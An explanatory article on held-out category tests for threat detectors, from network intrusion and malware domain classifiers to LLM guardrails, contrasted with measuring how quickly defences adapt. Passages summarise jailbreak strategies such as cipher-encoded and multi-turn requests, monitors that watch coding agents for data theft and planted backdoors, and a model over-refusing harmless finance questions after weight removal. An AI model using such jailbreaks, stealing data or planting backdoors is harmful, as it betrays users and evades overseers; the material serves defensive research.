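# Held-out category tests as a proxy for unknown future threats

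## How a held-out category test works

A held-out category test estimates how well a detection system will handle kinds of threat that its builders have never recorded. The builders take a known category of threat, such as port scans (probes that search a network for open entry points) or requests for help with fraud, and remove every example of it from the training data. They train the system on what remains and count how many of the removed examples it flags. Researchers run these tests on network intrusion detectors, malware classifiers and guardrails, which are separate models that screen an AI system's inputs or outputs for harmful content. People often treat the result as a forecast, reasoning that a guardrail that catches fraud requests without any fraud in its training data should have a fair chance against whatever people come up with next.

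A detector cannot be tested on real future attacks while it is being built. A zero-day attack exploits a weakness that defenders do not yet know about. In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) point out that no one can collect and label samples of such an attack while building a detector, because the attack does not exist yet. Older intrusion detectors match traffic against signatures, which are addresses, file fingerprints and other traces of recorded attacks. Sarhan and colleagues cite an average of 312 days to assemble the full set of signatures for a new attack. Machine learning might detect new attacks sooner, since a new attack may behave like old ones even where its signature differs. An ordinary test cannot show whether it does, because it uses a random split, which divides the examples into training and test sets by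 chance. Every category appears in both sets, so the score measures performance on new examples of familiar threats.

### The protocol

The full procedure, leave-one-category-out, runs as follows.

1. Sort the known threats into categories, and collect harmless examples too.
2. Remove every example of one category from the training data.
3. Train the detector from scratch on the harmless examples and the remaining categories.
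4. Set the alarm threshold, using harmless examples only.
5. Run the detector on the removed category and record its detection rate, the share of those threats that it flags.
6. Put the category back, remove the next one, and repeat until each has had its turn. Then average the detection rates.

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags. A tester therefore picks a tolerable rate, say 1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of a reserved set of harmless examples exceed. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of detectors that read records of network traffic, does this with six families of attack. It retrains on harmless traffic plus five of the families,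 resets the threshold on the same harmless validation set, and measures detection of the sixth.

If the tester chose the cut-off or any other adjustable setting because it worked best on the withheld category, that category would effectively no longer be unseen. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), an evaluation of methods for recognising unfamiliar classes of image, says researchers must tune their methods on a separate group of validation classes, because tuning on the test classes breaks the assumption that those classes are unknown.

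Sarhan and colleagues define the procedure formally. With harmless traffic *b* and attack classes *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the training set for test *z* contains *b* and every attack class except *a*_z. Their "Zero-day Detection Rate" is 100 × TP / (TP + FN), where TP counts the examples of *a*_z that the detector flags and FN counts those it misses. This rate matters because overall accuracy can hide a failure. One of their datasets, UNSW-NB15, is synthetic network traffic, about 87% of which is harmless. When they withheld an attack class called Fuzzers, a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) classified 96.92% of all records correctly but detected only 14.77% of the Fuzzers.

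### A small example

In an invented example, a company builds a guardrail for a chatbot. It has 1,000 harmful requests in each of four categories (fraud, malware, harassment and weapons) and a large stock of harmless ones, and it accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. For the random split, it trains one detector on 800 requests from each category and tests it on the other 200. For leave-one-category-out, it trains four detectors, each with one category left out. The detector tested on all 1,000 weapons requests is trained on the 3,000 requests about fraud, malware and harassment.

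| Category | Detection rate, random split | Detection rate, category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 98% | 88% |
| Malware | 97% | 81% |
| Harassment | 95% | 74% |
| Weapons | 94% | 17% |
| Average | 96% | 65% |

Both columns use the same data and training method. The company can use the 96% as its estimate for more fraud, malware, harassment and weapons requests like those on file, and the 65% as its estimate for a category it has no examples of. The 65% is an average that doesn't describe any of the four categories well, and a company that published only that figure would hide the weapons result.

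Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random threat above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes comparison easy but can also mislead. Suppose the 830 weapons requests the guardrail missed all score higher than exactly 95% of harmless requests. None reaches the 99% mark that triggers an alarm, yet the AUROC for weapons is about 0.96. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* treats AUROC as a secondary measure because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use.

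Real results can be as uneven as the invented ones. Sarhan and colleagues scored each attack class in UNSW-NB15 twice, once with the class in the training data and once without. Withholding Fuzzers cut its detection rate by around 70 percentage points for both a random forest and a small neural network. Detection of Generic fell from 100% to 59% with the random forest, but only to 96% with the network. Across all nine classes, detection averaged 80.67% for the random forest and 85.5% for the network. Some of the drop for Fuzzers may come from a stricter cut-off, because the random forest's false-positive rate was 0.06% with Fuzzers withheld and between 0.33% and 0.38% with any other class withheld. Resetting the threshold to a fixed false-positive rate removes this problem.

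### Flagging, recognising as new, and naming

The guardrail in the example only has to flag weapons requests as harmful. It can do that without detecting that weapons are a new category, because a weapons request may score high just for resembling a fraud request.

Recognising that an input belongs to no known category is a different task, which computer-vision researchers call open-set recognition. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines it as sorting inputs among the known classes while also scoring whether each input belongs to any of them. The standard benchmarks also withhold classes. With CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, researchers train on six classes and keep four as unknowns, repeat this over five different divisions of the classes, and report the average AUROC. That AUROC measures how well the system separates known from unknown inputs, not whether it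 detects harm. A burst of questions about a newly released video game would be new but harmless, and a system that raised an alarm at everything unfamiliar would wrongly flag it as a threat. Low confidence does not reliably identify new inputs either. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, states that "Uncertain is not unknown", because an unknown input may not look uncertain to the system.

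Naming the new category requires still more, because the system needs some information from which to identify it. In zero-shot learning, that information comes from descriptions. For example, a system with no labelled images of zebras may have a list of their attributes. In the easier form of zero-shot test, the system chooses only among unseen classes, while in the generalised form it chooses among seen and unseen classes together. Sarhan and colleagues borrow both the term and the generalised design, mixing the withheld attack with known attacks and harmless traffic in their test sets, but they score only whether the detector calls the withheld attack malicious. "Zero-shot" in a security paper may therefore refer to plain flagging, in which case a good result is little evidence of whether the system could tell an analyst what kind of attack had arrived.

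Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers use the terms in its title interchangeably, although the test protocols differ. In their scheme, a model for open-set recognition is trained on some of the classes in a dataset and tested on all of them, and novelty detection is the extreme case with a single training class. Tests of out-of-distribution detection typically take their unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset.

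### Other things a tester can withhold

Withholding a dataset and withholding a category can give quite different results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on repeated random splits but 0.912 when Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time. Much of the gap came from clues to a prompt's source. Several of the datasets contain only attacks and several contain only harmless text, so anything that identifies the source, such as the formatting of an email, also indicates whether the prompt is malicious. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

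If the withheld attacks in a category test come from the same collections as the training attacks, a detector can catch them by their formatting, and its score will overstate its ability to detect new kinds of attack. Fomin makes this criticism of an earlier detector whose developers withheld types of attack but trained and tested within the same datasets. Conversely, removing one collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leaves the other jailbreak collections in the training data, so the detector has still seen that category.

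In a time-ordered split, every training example is older than every test example. If the tester follows some strict rules about dates, the test set reflects what actually happened after the training period. It may or may not contain new categories, depending on what attackers did in that time, and much of it will usually belong to categories already in the training data.

Testers can also keep the category and change the attack. For example, they can slow down port scans that the detector already catches, or make small changes to the numerical features of malicious traffic until the score drops. This measures robustness to evasion. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compares this robustness, measured as the lowest detection rate over a set of deliberate alterations, with zero-day generalization, measured as the mean detection rate over withheld families. It uses the same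 alarm threshold for both and concludes that they are different properties.

### Where the practice came from

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory provided an early and influential model in security with two evaluations it ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The laboratory built a test network that imitated traffic at a small Air Force base and launched attacks on it. For the first round, which Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, six research groups received seven weeks of labelled training data and later two weeks of unlabelled test data. The test data included types of attack that the training data lacked, four of which the laboratory had devised. At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They detected fewer than 25% of the new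 attacks in each of two categories, those that disrupt a service and those that give an outsider access to a machine. The three leading systems missed all four types of attack that the laboratory had devised.

The systems caught new scanning attacks much more often, because these attacks used the same protocols and services as the old scans and most of them touched more than a hundred addresses or ports in a short time. On average, the systems caught stealthy versions of attacks about as often as plain ones. So the 1998 detection rates already differed between altered attacks and new ones, and between new attacks that resembled earlier ones and those that did not.

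The second round made new attacks a central concern. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that the best system in each category detected, on average, 72% of old, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones, again at 10 false alarms a day. The scoring was also lenient because it ignored any attack that a system's designers had not meant it to detect. The evaluators scored identification separately from detection. One expert system gave the right category for 91% of the attacks it detected, but it detected only 85 of the 169 within its scope.

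Participants in these evaluations could not tune their systems to the hidden attacks because they did not know what those attacks were. In today's leave-one-category-out tests, a researcher who withholds fraud from a public dataset knows that the test will be fraud. But the 72% and the 19% describe different attacks, so some of the gap may exist only because the new attacks were harder to spot. Sarhan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing results on the same attack with and without training on it.

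Computer vision researchers came to withhold classes for different reasons. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, observed that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and that labelled images exist for very few. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, linked them to a table of 85 attributes, and showed that a system could use those attributes to detect animals absent from its training images. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), considered unknown classes for which the system has no description. An ordinary classifier trained to separate dogs, birds and frogs assigns every possible image to one of the three, so it can label a raccoon a dog however little it resembles any dog in the training set. They argued that "unknown" should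 always be a possible answer, and they proposed a formula for how open a test is, based on the numbers of classes in training and testing.

### Reading the score

A low score is fairly easy to interpret. The detector missed a real threat when all it lacked was examples of that threat. Strictly speaking, this is a weakness of the training method, since the deployed version will have trained on every category.

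A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the training recipe could generalize from these particular categories to the one left out. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* calls its procedure "a controlled proxy for zero-day attacks" because the network and feature extraction method stay fixed and only the presence of one family in the training data changes. A tester can therefore attribute a miss to that family's absence from training. But the test also excludes everything else that will have changed by the time a real new attack arrives, including the ordinary traffic and what attackers have learned about the detector. Lippmann and colleagues warned in their 1999 report that performance on their attacks might not represent performance on more recent ones. The guardrail's 65% would work as a forecast only if a fifth category were related to the first four roughly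 as each of those is to the other three, and the test offers no way to check that.

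## The case for withholding known categories

Builders have to decide whether to deploy a detector without knowing how the next threat will relate to the known ones. A random split is little help, because a detector that has only memorised the known attacks can score close to 100% on it. Testing the detector on a category withheld from training reveals this weakness before deployment.

The test also uses labelled data that the builder already has and adds only one round of training per category. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* describes the added work as "a few extra training runs", and its main experiment, with four detectors, six families of attack and five repetitions, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor in Google's Colab service. A guardrail built on a large language model would take far more computing to retrain. Other researchers can download the same public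 data and repeat the test, which they can't do with a company's private incident records. Because the test is controlled, a poor score is easier to explain than one from a different network, where the traffic, equipment and attacks all change at once.

### Nine classes of network attack

Sarhan and colleagues withheld each known class of network attack in turn to simulate a zero-day, and found that the detectors still caught most of the withheld classes. They ran the test on the original UNSW-NB15 dataset and on a version that described the same recorded traffic with 43 features based on NetFlow, a common format for summarising network connections. The table gives the share of each withheld class that the detectors flagged.

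| Withheld class | Random forest, original features | Neural network, original features | Random forest, NetFlow | Neural network, NetFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 94% | 90% | 59% | 81% |
| Fuzzers | 15% | 20% | 51% | 76% |
| Generic | 59% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reconnaissance | 89% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS (denial of service) | 97% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Analysis | 81% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
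| Backdoor | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Shellcode | 91% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Worms | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 81% | 86% | 87% | 92% |

Sarhan and colleagues conclude that such detectors can, "somewhat surprisingly", protect organisations against most zero-day attacks to a significant extent. For comparison, they cite an experiment in which Snort, a well-known signature-based detector, detected 17% of 183 attacks that its rules did not cover. The comparison is loose because those were different attacks on a different network, but it suggests why people who build learning detectors find these tests encouraging.

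The exceptions are just as useful to a builder. With the original features, both detectors missed most Fuzzers, which are attacks that bombard a program with random input. Switching to NetFlow features raised the random forest's detection of Fuzzers from 15% to 51% but cut its detection of Exploits from 94% to 59%, although the underlying attacks were the same. How unfamiliar an attack looks to a detector therefore depends partly on the features the builder chose. Sarhan and colleagues suggest using the test to select features and tune models, which would require holding back other categories for the final score.

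To try to explain the failures, they also measured how far the features in the training set differed from those in the test set for each withheld class. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was around 0.2 for most classes, and the detectors caught most of those attacks. With NetFlow features, it was 1.0 for Exploits and 0.9 for Fuzzers, the two classes that the detectors missed most often.

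Sarhan and colleagues report a strong correlation between distance and detection, but the results on the original features fit it less well. On those features, Generic was the most distant class, at 1.0, and the neural network still caught 96% of it. Exploits and Fuzzers were about equally distant, at 0.5, yet the random forest caught 94% of Exploits and 15% of Fuzzers. The measure also compares whole datasets, so a large class can shift it more than a small one. Dissimilarity probably makes attacks harder to catch, but a builder could not have used this measure to tell which class to worry about.

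### Ninety-four families of malware

Nine classes is a small number to generalise from, and malware has many more. An infected computer usually has to contact the malware operator's server for instructions, and defenders can easily block a fixed address. Many malware families therefore contain a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of random-looking domain names. The malware tries them one by one, and the operator can predict the list and register one of the names in advance. Each algorithm produces names in its own style, so the families make natural categories.

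Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer (2022), in *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information*, withheld each of 94 families in turn, training 59,690 classifiers in all. They also report earlier tests that only required a detector to flag the withheld family's domain names as malicious. In one test, which covered 59 families, a system called FANCI flagged an average of 96.4% of a withheld family's names, with a false-positive rate of 0.24%. In a similar evaluation, several neural networks flagged 97.0% to 97.3% with fewer false alarms. On this evidence, detection carries over almost completely to withheld families.

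Drichel and colleagues set the harder task of labeling the withheld names as belonging to a new family. They deliberately kept every other known family in the training data, because a classifier trained on more families is more likely to misclassify a new one as one of them. For the same reason, they doubted results from an earlier system whose developers had used only ten families.

In their best method, a neural network first assigns each name either to a known family or to harmless traffic. If it picks a family, the system compares the name with a pattern of that family's permitted lengths, characters and endings, which a person can check by hand. If the family could not have produced the name, the system labels it as new. The method's average F1 score on withheld families was 31.8%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of "new" labels that are right and the share of withheld names that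 get that label.) Scores again varied widely across the 94 families. Fourteen scored above 80%, the best reached 97%, the median was 19%, and some scored zero.

Resemblance between families explains many of the failures. The system assigned more than 90% of the names from a family called Emotet to another called Ramnit. Both use 16 letters from a to y, and Ramnit's pattern fits every Emotet name. Some families even generate identical names. For example, Vidro also generates 79% of Oderoor's names. This resemblance makes a withheld family hard to recognise as new but easy to flag as malicious, which helps a builder who only wants an alarm. However, some of the very high flagging rates may reflect closely similar families in the training data, in which case withholding one family removed very little information.

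Drichel and colleagues then ran the method on real traffic. They trained it on the malicious names known by September 2019 and applied it to 26 million names that computers on a university network had looked up unsuccessfully that month. It labelled 110,284 of them as new. After filtering out obvious false alarms and grouping the rest, the researchers judged from the names' structure and number that two groups, totalling 35,814 names, came from unknown algorithms. They had no sample of the malware to confirm this, and nobody can say how many unknown families the method missed. Although the method scored only 31.8% on withheld families, it found plausible new ones in practice, partly because malware generates so many names that an analyst needs to catch only some of them.

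### Altered attacks are an easier test

Researchers who want a stand-in for new attacks sometimes alter known ones, blend two of them, or train a model to generate variants. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested whether a detector that withstands these attacks would also catch new ones. The original plan was to use altered and mixed attacks as the zero-day test and to withhold whole families only as a sanity check. The altered attacks proved a poor stand-in for the withheld families, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

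The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark of network traffic captured over five days. After cleaning, it contained about 1.7 million flows, each a record of one network connection. The attacks fell into six families: denial of service (DoS), DoS from many machines at once (DDoS), port scans, brute-force password guessing, botnet traffic and web attacks. The study compared four detectors. Two combine decision trees: a random forest and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The other two are small neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. Each ran with five random seeds, which changed the data split, the sample and the starting weights, and with an alarm threshold set to target a false-positive rate of 1%. All four detected at least 99.9% of new attacks from families they had trained on.

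The alterations changed only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could plausibly control, such as the size and timing of packets the attacker's own machine sends. They did not change the victim's replies. Under the main limit, an alteration could at most roughly double a typical feature. The methods ranged from random changes to searches that query the detector repeatedly and keep any change that lowers its score. The first row of the table gives each detector's lowest detection rate across all these methods. The other rows give its average detection rate, over the five seeds, when a family was missing from training.

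| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, altered | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| DoS withheld | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS withheld | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans withheld | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Brute force withheld | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet withheld | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
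| Web attacks withheld | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of withheld families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The gap between the first row and the last ranges from 24 to 72 percentage points. Every detector caught DDoS attacks it had not trained on, plausibly because they resemble the DoS attacks still in the training data. But the neural networks missed about 96% of withheld DoS attacks, even though they had trained on DDoS attacks.

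The study rules out three explanations for the gap. The first is that the alterations were too weak to fool the tree-based detectors. An exact solver searched the whole permitted range of alterations for a sample of attacks and certified that at least 99.8% of those attacks could not evade detection. The second is that the gap came from internal inconsistencies in many of the altered records, such as a byte rate that did not equal bytes divided by duration. Recalculating those features still left gaps of 24 to 70 points. The third is that the random split between training and test data created the gap. The study repeated the comparison for three detectors, training on the earliest 70% of each family's traffic and testing on the rest, and the gap stayed between 29 and 62 points.

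The size of the alteration matters. When the study raised the limit so that a typical feature could change about fivefold, the convolutional network caught only 18.7% of altered attacks, compared with 25.8% of attacks from withheld families. The study treats changes that large as a stress test and leaves them out of the comparison, so the finding that alteration is the easier test applies only to modest changes.

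Results for a withheld family could also vary widely between runs. The transformer caught 88.2% of withheld botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. The botnet test set was small, at 221 flows per run, but results also varied for port scans, which had 2,309. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. Whether a detector catches a new family can thus depend on which examples of the old families were in its training sample, so a builder who ran the test only once could get either result.

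Perhaps no detector could catch these families without raising more false alarms. The study tested two detectors that train on harmless traffic alone and flag whatever looks unusual. An isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, caught an average of 10.5% of the attacks. An autoencoder, which flags records it cannot reconstruct well, caught 4.6%. Their AUROCs were respectable, at 0.88 and 0.90, but few attacks looked stranger than the oddest 1% of harmless traffic. All four detectors trained on known attacks did better on average, so they had learned more than a list of old attacks.

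The study also retrained the two tree-based detectors to name the known families and to raise an alarm whenever they gave low confidence that traffic was harmless. The random forest's mean on withheld families fell to 67.0% and XGBoost's rose to 52.7%. Both means were still far below the detectors' scores on altered attacks.

A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, gave the same overall result with three detectors and three seeds. Detection of altered attacks stayed above 96%, while mean detection of withheld families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network. Results for individual families differed greatly between the datasets, with XGBoost catching 4% of withheld brute-force attacks in the 2017 data and 100% in the 2018 data. A result for "brute force" evidently depends on the dataset's particular brute-force attacks and the other attacks recorded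 alongside them.

This is good evidence that withholding a family is a harder test than modestly altering one, and that a builder who reports only results on altered attacks will overrate a detector. But the study gives no evidence that withheld families resemble future attacks. It includes no attack that appeared after its data was collected, and within each dataset the withheld families came from the same capture as the training families. A new attack could be easier or harder to detect than any of the six withheld families.

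### Why detection might carry over

The case would be stronger if there were reason to expect different threats to have something in common. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer such a reason for harmful text. They looked for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) that help it produce harmful answers.

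For each weight *w*, the researchers computed *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where the loss *L* is low when the model gives a particular harmful answer a high probability. A negative value means that setting *w* to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. They ranked the weights by this score, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the top-ranked ones to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers in three models, even when the researchers had disabled the models' ability to refuse. The removal left most other abilities largely intact.

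Orgad and colleagues then ran, in effect, a held-out category test. They selected weights using one type of harm, such as malware, and measured how removing them affected another, such as privacy violations. They excluded requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. The effect carried over strongly between almost all pairs. Removing weights found through malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, whereas removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. If different harms depend on some of the same parts of a model, a detector trained on some of them might pick up a signal that the others share.

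That last step is weaker than it looks, because most guardrails need to recognise harm, not produce it. Orgad and colleagues searched separately for the weights used to generate harmful text, refuse requests, explain why a request is harmful and detect that it is. These sets barely overlapped, with a similarity below 0.033 on a scale where 1 means identical. Models that had lost much of their ability to write harmful answers could still recognise harmful requests. Shared weights for producing harm are therefore only indirect evidence that detection will transfer.

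In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch AI coding agents for six categories of unauthorised action, including data theft and hidden backdoors. One monitor was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with example violations in its prompt. The researchers removed one category's examples at a time and measured the early intervention rate, which is the share of detected violations where the first alert came at the first rogue step or within three steps after it. The rate averaged 0.02 below the monitor's overall figure of 0.59. A monitor built from 847 fixed text patterns averaged 0.07 below its overall rate of 0.26. Felicia and colleagues interpret these results as strong generalisation by the language model.

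The experiment supports much less than that. The model's pretraining data almost certainly covered data theft and backdoors, so deleting examples from the prompt doesn't remove what it learned about them. The measure covers timing but not missed violations, so it could stay high even if the monitor missed most of the withheld category. Each category should be compared with its own score before the deletion, but the 0.02 compares it with the average for all categories. The fixed-pattern monitor does no training, so withholding a category should change nothing, yet all six of its reported scores are below its overall score.

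Even a firmly established mechanism shared by known harms may not cover a new one. Orgad and colleagues compared only harms that developers already know about and train models to refuse, and that training seems to help create the shared mechanism. In one family of models, they disabled refusal and removed the key weights, with a fixed limit on lost accuracy. Harmful output fell by 38.5% in a version trained on example answers and by 94.1% after further training to prefer good answers over bad ones. Developers would not have trained models to refuse a harm that none of them had thought of.

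Orgad and colleagues' own results include a kind of misbehaviour that the shared mechanism does not cover. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent this effect, and the researchers had to find a different set of weights to prevent it. The mechanism also affected harmless questions. After they removed the harmful-answer weights from a Llama model, it refused 70% of innocent questions about personal finance, up from 2%, presumably because those questions resemble financial requests it had learned to refuse. A detector that relied on a similar signal could miss new harms that the signal does not cover and raise false alarms about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

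## The case for measuring adaptation instead

Some researchers doubt that any known category can stand in for an unknown one. They would rather measure how soon a system detects a new threat and learns to stop it.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why few organisations relied on machine learning to detect network intrusions when it had succeeded in so many other fields. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to its training data than at finding something new. A spam filter, for example, learns from large collections of spam and legitimate mail, then sorts each new message by which collection it resembles. A detector meant to catch novel attacks has no examples of them to learn from. It can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag everything else, but that works only if its model of normal traffic is nearly complete.

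If Sommer and Paxson are right, a detector catches a withheld category mostly because that category resembles the ones in its training data. Nobody can check for the same resemblance in a threat that doesn't exist yet. Sommer and Paxson advised builders to narrow the range of attacks a detector targets and to study closely why it succeeds or fails, but they did not propose measuring adaptation.

### Attackers respond to the defence

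A real attacker can make a few attempts, see which ones fail and carry on with whatever works, whereas the people who produced the attacks in a withheld category usually knew nothing about the detector being tested. This makes average scores misleading. In the network study described earlier, the XGBoost detector caught 40% of attacks from withheld families on average but only 4% of brute-force attacks. An intruder who could choose between methods would guess passwords, so the defender's losses would depend on the 4% detection rate rather than the average. A fixed test set cannot reproduce this choice because its contents do not change in response to the defence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security evaluations must keep changing because real adversaries tailor their techniques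 to particular defences.

A defender who learns from each attack may not need to predict the next one. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved a version of this claim in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. They modelled a system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it costlier for the attacker to take. The attacker sees the allocation, picks a route and collects a reward at each point along it. The attacker's return is the total reward divided by the total cost.

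The learning defender in this model knows nothing about a step until an attacker uses it. After each attack, the defender shifts some money towards the steps on the attacker's route, favouring those that are easier to defend. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return is at most 1 + ε times what it would be against the best fixed defence, where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds even though the designer of the fixed defence knows the whole system in advance. The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move money without penalty, and that the defender sees every attack after it happens.

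### What to measure

A test of adaptation introduces something new partway through and measures how the system responds. *NovelGym* (2024), a platform for testing AI agents in simulated worlds, records the agent's performance before the change, the immediate drop, the time it takes to adapt and its performance afterwards. The test should also count false alarms, because a system that constantly flags changes will never miss a real one. DARPA SAIL-ON, a research programme on AI systems that face unexpected changes, therefore reports the percentage of trials in which a system flagged a change before one occurred.

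SAIL-ON also separates the teams that invent the changes from the teams that build the systems, as *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes. In one test, an independent evaluator ran trials of 100 Monopoly games and altered the game partway through each trial. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that one agent won 76% of games before any change and between 29% and 94% afterwards, depending on the change. Its accuracy in detecting changes ranged from 32% to 90%. Detection and performance need separate scores, because after one hard change the agent still won 82% of games even though its detection accuracy was only 32%.

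In security, the attacks that get through before a defense is updated also matter. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends tracking detection, cumulative harm and long-term usefulness while attackers adapt. Suppose 100 requests of a new harmful kind arrive each day, and two guardrails will each block all of them once updated. Guardrail A blocks 60% before its update, which takes ten days. Guardrail B blocks only 20%, but its update takes two days. A lets through 400 requests and B lets through 160, although a held-out category test would have ranked A far ahead.

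### Open-world recognition

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, turned noticing and learning into a formal task for image classifiers. Open-set recognition ends when the system rejects an unfamiliar input. Open-world recognition goes on from there:

1. **Reject.** The system compares each image with the classes it knows and labels it "unknown" if it fits none of them.
2. **Label.** People examine the rejected images and name any new classes among them.
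3. **Learn.** The system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch.
4. **Repeat.** The system starts again with the larger set of known classes.

To test this, Bendale and Boult took 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and designated half as known and half as unknown. In one experiment the system trained on 50 known classes and then learned more until it had 200. In another it went from 200 to 500. At each stage they tested it on the classes it had learned so far, mixed with 100, 200 or 500 unknown classes. Their error score adds two fractions:

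error = (share of known-class images with the wrong label) + (share of unknown-class images not labelled "unknown")

The worst possible score is 2. A single held-out test would measure this error for one fixed set of known classes. Repeating the test as the set grows also shows whether the system can learn new classes without losing the old ones, and whether it still rejects unfamiliar images after learning more classes.

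Bendale and Boult took a standard method that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average and added a rule that rejects images too far from every average. Learning a new class takes little more than computing its average. The standard method did much worse once the test included unknown classes, because it could not reject anything. The version with rejection declined far less, and in the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, it improved on the standard method by almost 74%.

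However, the experiment did not join the steps into a full cycle. The system learned classes from the known half on a fixed schedule, whether or not it had first rejected images of them. Failing to notice a class therefore never delayed learning it, though it would in real use. The score also did not include the speed of updates.

A deployed system must also decide which unfamiliar inputs are worth learning. *Model Evaluation for Domain Identification of Unknown Classes in Open-World Recognition* (Alfarisy, Ong and Malik, 2023) gives the example of a waste-collecting robot that keeps encountering objects that are not waste. A guardrail has the same problem with inputs that are new but harmless.

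### One example of each jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of adaptation for guardrails in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of release. The researchers proposed watching for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, blocking the whole class it belongs to.

The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies, such as writing a harmful request in cipher or leading up to it over several turns of conversation. They assumed the guardrail's developers had found one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, using different harmful requests, and the researchers trained the guardrail on these along with harmless queries.

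On average across three protected models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies on new requests and more than 15-fold for variants that the guardrail had not seen. In the cipher strategy, for instance, the training examples used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

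The update slightly increased refusals of harmless queries. The researchers note that the increase may have been small partly because the guardrail was trained on harmless queries from the same collection as the test. They did not measure whether the update made the guardrail worse at blocking older threats it already blocked. Because the guardrail learned all six strategies at once, the experiment also could not show whether learning a new strategy weakens defences against earlier ones.

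### A guardrail that retrains in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did measure performance on older threats, using a guardrail in commercial use. The guardrail, from the security company Sangfor, is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each update responded to a threat that the version in use at the time had missed. Some threats put familiar harms in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Others were new categories of harm in ordinary language, such as dangerous safety advice.

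For each threat, Sangfor's staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. The system keeps every valid sample that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new guardrail from the base model on these samples and those kept from earlier rounds. The new version goes into service if its F1 score, which reflects both missed threats and harmless inputs wrongly blocked, reaches 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise the system trains it further or generates new data.

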